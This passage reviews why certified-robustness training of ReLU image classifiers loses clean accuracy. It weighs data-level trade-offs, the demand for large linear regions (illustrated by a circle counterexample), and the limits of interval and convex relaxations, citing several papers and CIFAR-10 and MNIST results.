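Interval-trained ReLU networks still depend on units staying on or off. According to Mao and colleagues, every interval-based method they tested uses Shi and colleagues' regulariser, which controls these states. The verifiers also use the network's linear pieces when they branch.

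Han and Kim's grafting method uses local linearity more directly, but in their comparison it certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than newer interval-based methods did.

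## Does the loss come from robustness or from the demand for linearity?

MMR raised clean error in every main comparison, but training methods that don't measure linear regions also lose accuracy. The loss has three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Accuracy and robustness may conflict on the data itself. Keeping each ball inside one linear region may rule out classifiers that are both accurate and robust. The bounds used in training may also be so loose that a network can satisfy them only by losing accuracy.

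### When the data force a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is an independent normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, and is only weakly correlated with the label.

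The average of the faint features has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, so it predicts the label better than $x_1$ does. For $d = 784$, $\eta$ is about 0.107, roughly a tenth of the noise in each feature.

An attacker with $l_\infty$ radius $2\eta$, or about 0.21, can shift every faint feature by $2\eta$ against the label. Their mean becomes $-\eta y$, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls below 1%. The same attacker cannot change the sign of $x_1$.

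A cleverer classifier cannot avoid the problem. Take an input with label $+1$ and a correct $x_1$, and let the attacker reverse its faint features. It now has the same distribution as an unperturbed input with label $-1$ and a wrong $x_1$, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Correct values of $x_1$ are 19 times as common as wrong ones. A classifier with clean error $\delta$ therefore has robust accuracy of at most

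$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% on both. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

This proves that a conflict is possible but doesn't establish that one exists in images. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to features that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one gives no weight to features whose correlation is below a threshold. When they included more of the weak features in ordinary training, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced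 it when the full dataset was used.

### How far apart are the classes?

If two images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them do not overlap, and a classifier can be right on both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest $l_\infty$ distances between images of different classes:

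| Data | Usual radius | Two training images | Test image and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Images from different classes are always more than twice the usual radius apart, except for a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. MMR lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 points at radius 2/255, but the closest training images from different classes are about 27 radii apart, so the loss cannot come from overlap between the balls around them.

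For separated classes, a robust and accurate classifier always exists. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the sets of all inputs in two classes, at least $2r$ apart, and let

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}.$$

At an input in $X^+$, the distance to $X^+$ is zero and the distance to $X^-$ is at least $2r$, so $f \geq 1$. A step of length $t$ changes each distance by at most $t$, so it changes $f$ by at most $t/r$. The sign of $f$ therefore stays correct for every step shorter than $r$, and the same argument works for $X^-$. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image data comes from current training methods and is not inherent. They add that the distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues is not separated in this way, because its normally distributed variables can take any value.

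One weakness of this reply is that it relies on distances between sampled images, and unseen images may lie closer together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such images must be rare if none appear in the test sets. A more serious weakness is that computing $f$ requires complete knowledge of both classes. If $f$ is computed from a training set alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier with no guarantee on new images.

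*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that there can be a very wide gap between the robust accuracy that is possible and what a learner can achieve. It describes a family of distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One fragile feature reveals the label in all of them, so a simple learner reaches 100% clean accuracy. The robust features also determine the label, but the rule differs between distributions. Every learner's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

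Experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Yang and colleagues trained the networks in this table at $l_\infty$ radius 0.031 and attacked them with ten steps of PGD, so their true robust accuracy may be lower than measured. TRADES penalises changes in the network's output under perturbation, and locally linear regularisation (LLR) penalises departures from local linearity.

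| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% |
| LLR | 100% | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% |

The adversarially trained network correctly classifies 99.8% of its training images, and about 93% of them under attack, so most of the loss appears on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovers part of this loss. On the house numbers, it raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and clean accuracy remained far below that of ordinary training.

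In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) suggests one possible reason for the loss is that a boundary that avoids every ball may be more complex and harder to learn. Zhao lists as an open question whether robust training can keep useful features that are not robust.

### One region per ball can force an error

None of this evidence involves linear regions. A small example shows that requiring large regions can reduce accuracy even when the data allow a robust classifier.

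Place eight inputs of class A evenly on a circle of radius 3, and one input of class B at its centre. Let $u_1, \dots, u_8$ be the unit vectors from the centre towards the class A inputs, and predict class A wherever the margin

$$m(x) = \max_k \langle u_k, x\rangle - 1.5$$

is positive. In the $l_2$ ball of radius 1.2 around the input $3u_k$, the inner product $\langle u_k, x\rangle$ is at least 1.8, so $m \geq 0.3$. In the ball of the same radius around the centre, every inner product is at most 1.2, so $m \leq -0.3$. This classifier is therefore correct and robust at radius 1.2 on all nine inputs. A ReLU network can compute it, because $\max(a,b) = b + \max(0, a - b)$.

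Now take any ReLU network that classifies the eight class A inputs correctly and has $d_B \geq 1.2$ at each of them.

1. Neighbouring inputs on the circle are $6\sin 22.5^\circ \approx 2.296$ apart. This is less than 2.4, so the balls of radius 1.2 around them overlap.
2. Each ball lies inside one linear region, and two different regions have no interior points in common. Neighbouring inputs therefore share a region, and going round the circle, all eight share the same one.
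3. The region is convex, so it also contains the centre.
4. The margin is affine on the region, and the centre is the average of the eight inputs. The margin at the centre is therefore the average of eight positive margins, and the network predicts class A there.

The centre belongs to class B, so the network misclassifies it. The argument applies to a network of any size or depth, and to any $d_B$ above half the spacing (about 1.148).

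This limit is exact. Draw the four lines through the centre that pass midway between neighbouring class A inputs, and let $n_1, \dots, n_4$ be unit vectors perpendicular to them. The margin above can also be written as

$$m(x) = \sin 22.5^\circ \sum_{j=1}^4 |\langle n_j, x\rangle| - 1.5.$$

Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value, so a network with one hidden layer of eight units is enough. The four lines are the only boundaries between its linear regions, and each class A input is 1.148 from the nearest line. The network classifies all nine inputs correctly, and each has a minimal perturbation of 1.5.

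### Linearity or one activation pattern?

The example depends on what must stay constant inside each ball. Consider the function

$$g(x) = \max\left(-1,\ \min\left(1,\ \tfrac{10}{3}\,m(x)\right)\right).$$

The function $g$ equals 1 throughout the eight class A balls of radius 1.2 and $-1$ throughout the ball around the centre. It therefore classifies every ball correctly and is constant, hence affine, on each one. But in any ReLU network that computes $g$, some hidden unit must switch on or off inside at least one class A ball, although the switch does not affect the output there. In this example, accuracy is compatible with local linearity, but not with having a single activation pattern on each ball.

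The same is true of any finite sample from two classes that are more than $2r$ apart in $l_\infty$. In this norm, the distance to a finite set of inputs is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute the function $f$ defined earlier. Multiplying $f$ by a large enough constant and cutting it off at $-1$ and $1$ gives a network whose output is constant, with the correct sign, on every ball of radius $r$ around a sample point. Requiring the output to be linear on each ball therefore causes no loss of accuracy on the sample, though it may still make learning harder.

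### Does MMR run into this limit?

The circle example imposes a strict requirement, whereas the regulariser of Croce and colleagues is a soft penalty. With $\gamma_B = 1.2$, the wall term for the four-line network is only $1 - 1.148/1.2 \approx 0.043$ at each class A input, but it is 1 at the centre, where all four lines meet. Training could still produce a network that incurs these penalties and classifies the centre correctly, particularly if $\lambda$ is small.

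A smaller $\gamma_B$ would remove the conflict. A network with four hidden units can use four lines, each 1.96 from the centre, and each line can separate two neighbouring class A inputs from the centre. All nine inputs are then at least 0.81 from the nearest wall, and a suitable output threshold gives each of them a one-region certificate of 0.8. However, the best $\gamma_B$ in the experiments was usually 1.5 to 2 times the target radius. For a target of 0.8, that is 1.2 to 1.6, which no accurate network can satisfy at all eight class A inputs. The penalty may therefore push training towards an inaccurate network even when an accurate one can meet the target.

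Image data may not be arranged like the circle. The argument requires a chain of images of one class, each less than $2d_B$ from the next, whose convex hull contains an image of another class. Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes, not within them, so their results do not show whether such chains exist.

MMR's regions also do not meet the strict requirement. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average one-region certificate was smaller than the $l_2$ test radius. The strongest ROLL penalty put some digits from different classes in the same region, but accuracy barely fell. An affine function can still separate two classes within a region unless their convex hulls overlap there. The example therefore shows one way large regions can reduce accuracy, but nobody has shown that this effect explains MMR's accuracy losses on images.

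### Limits of interval bounds

MMR doesn't use a relaxation during training, so loose relaxations can't directly explain its loss of accuracy. They could explain the loss in methods that train on interval bounds or other relaxations. Like the one-region certificate, these bounds fail to certify some classifiers that are robust.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved such a limit using only three inputs on a line. The inputs $-2$ and $2$ belong to the negative class and $0$ to the positive class. Suppose that interval bounds prove a ReLU network correct around each input at every radius below 1. By continuity, the network's output is zero at both $-1$ and $1$. Their theorem implies that the interval bounds include zero on some interval strictly between these points. This contradicts the assumption, so no such network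 exists.

Interval bounds lose precision on the function $1 - |x|$, which classifies all three inputs correctly at every radius below 1. When the function is written as $1 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, its interval lower bound at radius $r$ around 0 is $1 - 2r$, because the bounds allow for both ReLUs equaling $r$ at once. Interval bounds therefore certify the middle input only up to radius 0.5.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit also applies at smaller radii. When inputs lie 2 apart on a line and alternate between classes, interval bounds cannot prove any such network correct at radius $\alpha \leq 1$ on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil + 5$ or more inputs, which is nine inputs at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1. Yet Mirman and colleagues show that one hidden layer is always enough for a robust classifier on a line if its robustness does not have to be proved with intervals.

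Deeper networks can have interval bounds arbitrarily close to exact. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain and any error $\epsilon > 0$, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within $\epsilon$ of the function's true range on every box in the domain. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites this theorem from earlier work by Baader, Mirman and Vechev.

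If classes are more than twice the radius apart, the distance-based function $f$ stays away from zero on every ball around a sample point. Applying the theorem to $f$ with a small enough $\epsilon$ gives a network that interval bounds can prove correct on the whole sample. The image samples that Yang and colleagues measured are separated this way at the usual radii, so interval bounds don't force errors on them. But the network may be extremely large, training may not find it, and it may do badly on new images.

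### Limits of tighter relaxations

Tighter relaxations also have limits. Baader and colleagues proved that a relaxation that treats each unit separately cannot give exact bounds on every box for any finite ReLU network computing $\max(x, y)$. For the network $y + \max(0, x - y)$ on the unit square, the triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by $(x - y + 1)/2$. This gives an upper bound of 1.5 at $x = y = 1$, although the true maximum is 1.

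The margin in the circle example is also a maximum, but a certificate needs only the correct sign, not an exact bound. On the four-line network, a linear relaxation with well-chosen slopes gives these $l_2$ radii:

| Certificate | Class A inputs | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 1.148 | 0 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | 0.980 |
| True distance | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The relaxation is exact for class A even though the balls cross walls. At the centre, its upper bound on the margin is $4r\sin 22.5^\circ - 1.5$, which reaches zero well before the true boundary.

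Treating several units together helps, but it does not remove the limit for every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layer maps a square onto a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two segments that continue along the axes to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A convex relaxation of that layer must include the point $(1,1)$, which no input produces. If the later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, the relaxation allows a minimum of 0, but the true minimum is 1. The paper proves that this error can be arbitrarily large, even for relaxations that treat any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them.

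They also prove that any continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network whose bounds are exact under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation of this kind. For $\max(x,y)$, considering the ReLU together with $y$ adds the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most $1 - y$, which lowers the upper bound on the maximum from 1.5 to 1. This suggests that training with such relaxations might reduce accuracy less, but the general construction uses the same exact bounds it is meant to find, and they leave practical training methods to future work.

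Baader and colleagues note that training on interval bounds consistently gives better results than training on tighter relaxations, so the looseness of the bounds does not by itself determine how much accuracy is lost. They cite Jovanović and colleagues, who attribute the difference to optimisation, because tighter relaxations can produce loss functions that jump or respond too sharply to changes in the weights. Interval training avoids these problems, though it still lowers clean accuracy.

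### Experiments that partly separate the explanations

None of these works varies one of the three possible causes while holding the other two fixed. The comparison by Croce and colleagues on the small CIFAR-10 network comes closest. At radius 2/255, adversarial training alone raised clean error by 2.4 percentage points, and adding MMR raised it by a further 8.3. Adversarial training uses neither region boundaries nor relaxations, so the 2.4-point rise comes from that method's resistance to attack. The further 8.3 points cannot all be due to larger regions, because the network trained with both methods also resisted attacks better.

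Their experiment without the wall term more directly isolates the effect of demanding large regions. In five of the pairs of networks, the term raised clean error by 0.4 to 1.4 points. This probably understates the loss of accuracy, because the experiment compared networks with similar clean error.

LLR encourages local linearity without requiring hidden units to keep their states. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points, compared with 10.3 for adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was about half that of adversarial training. A fair test of whether requiring large regions reduces accuracy would compare the clean error of networks with the same architecture and equal resistance to attack, trained with and without a penalty on nearby region boundaries.
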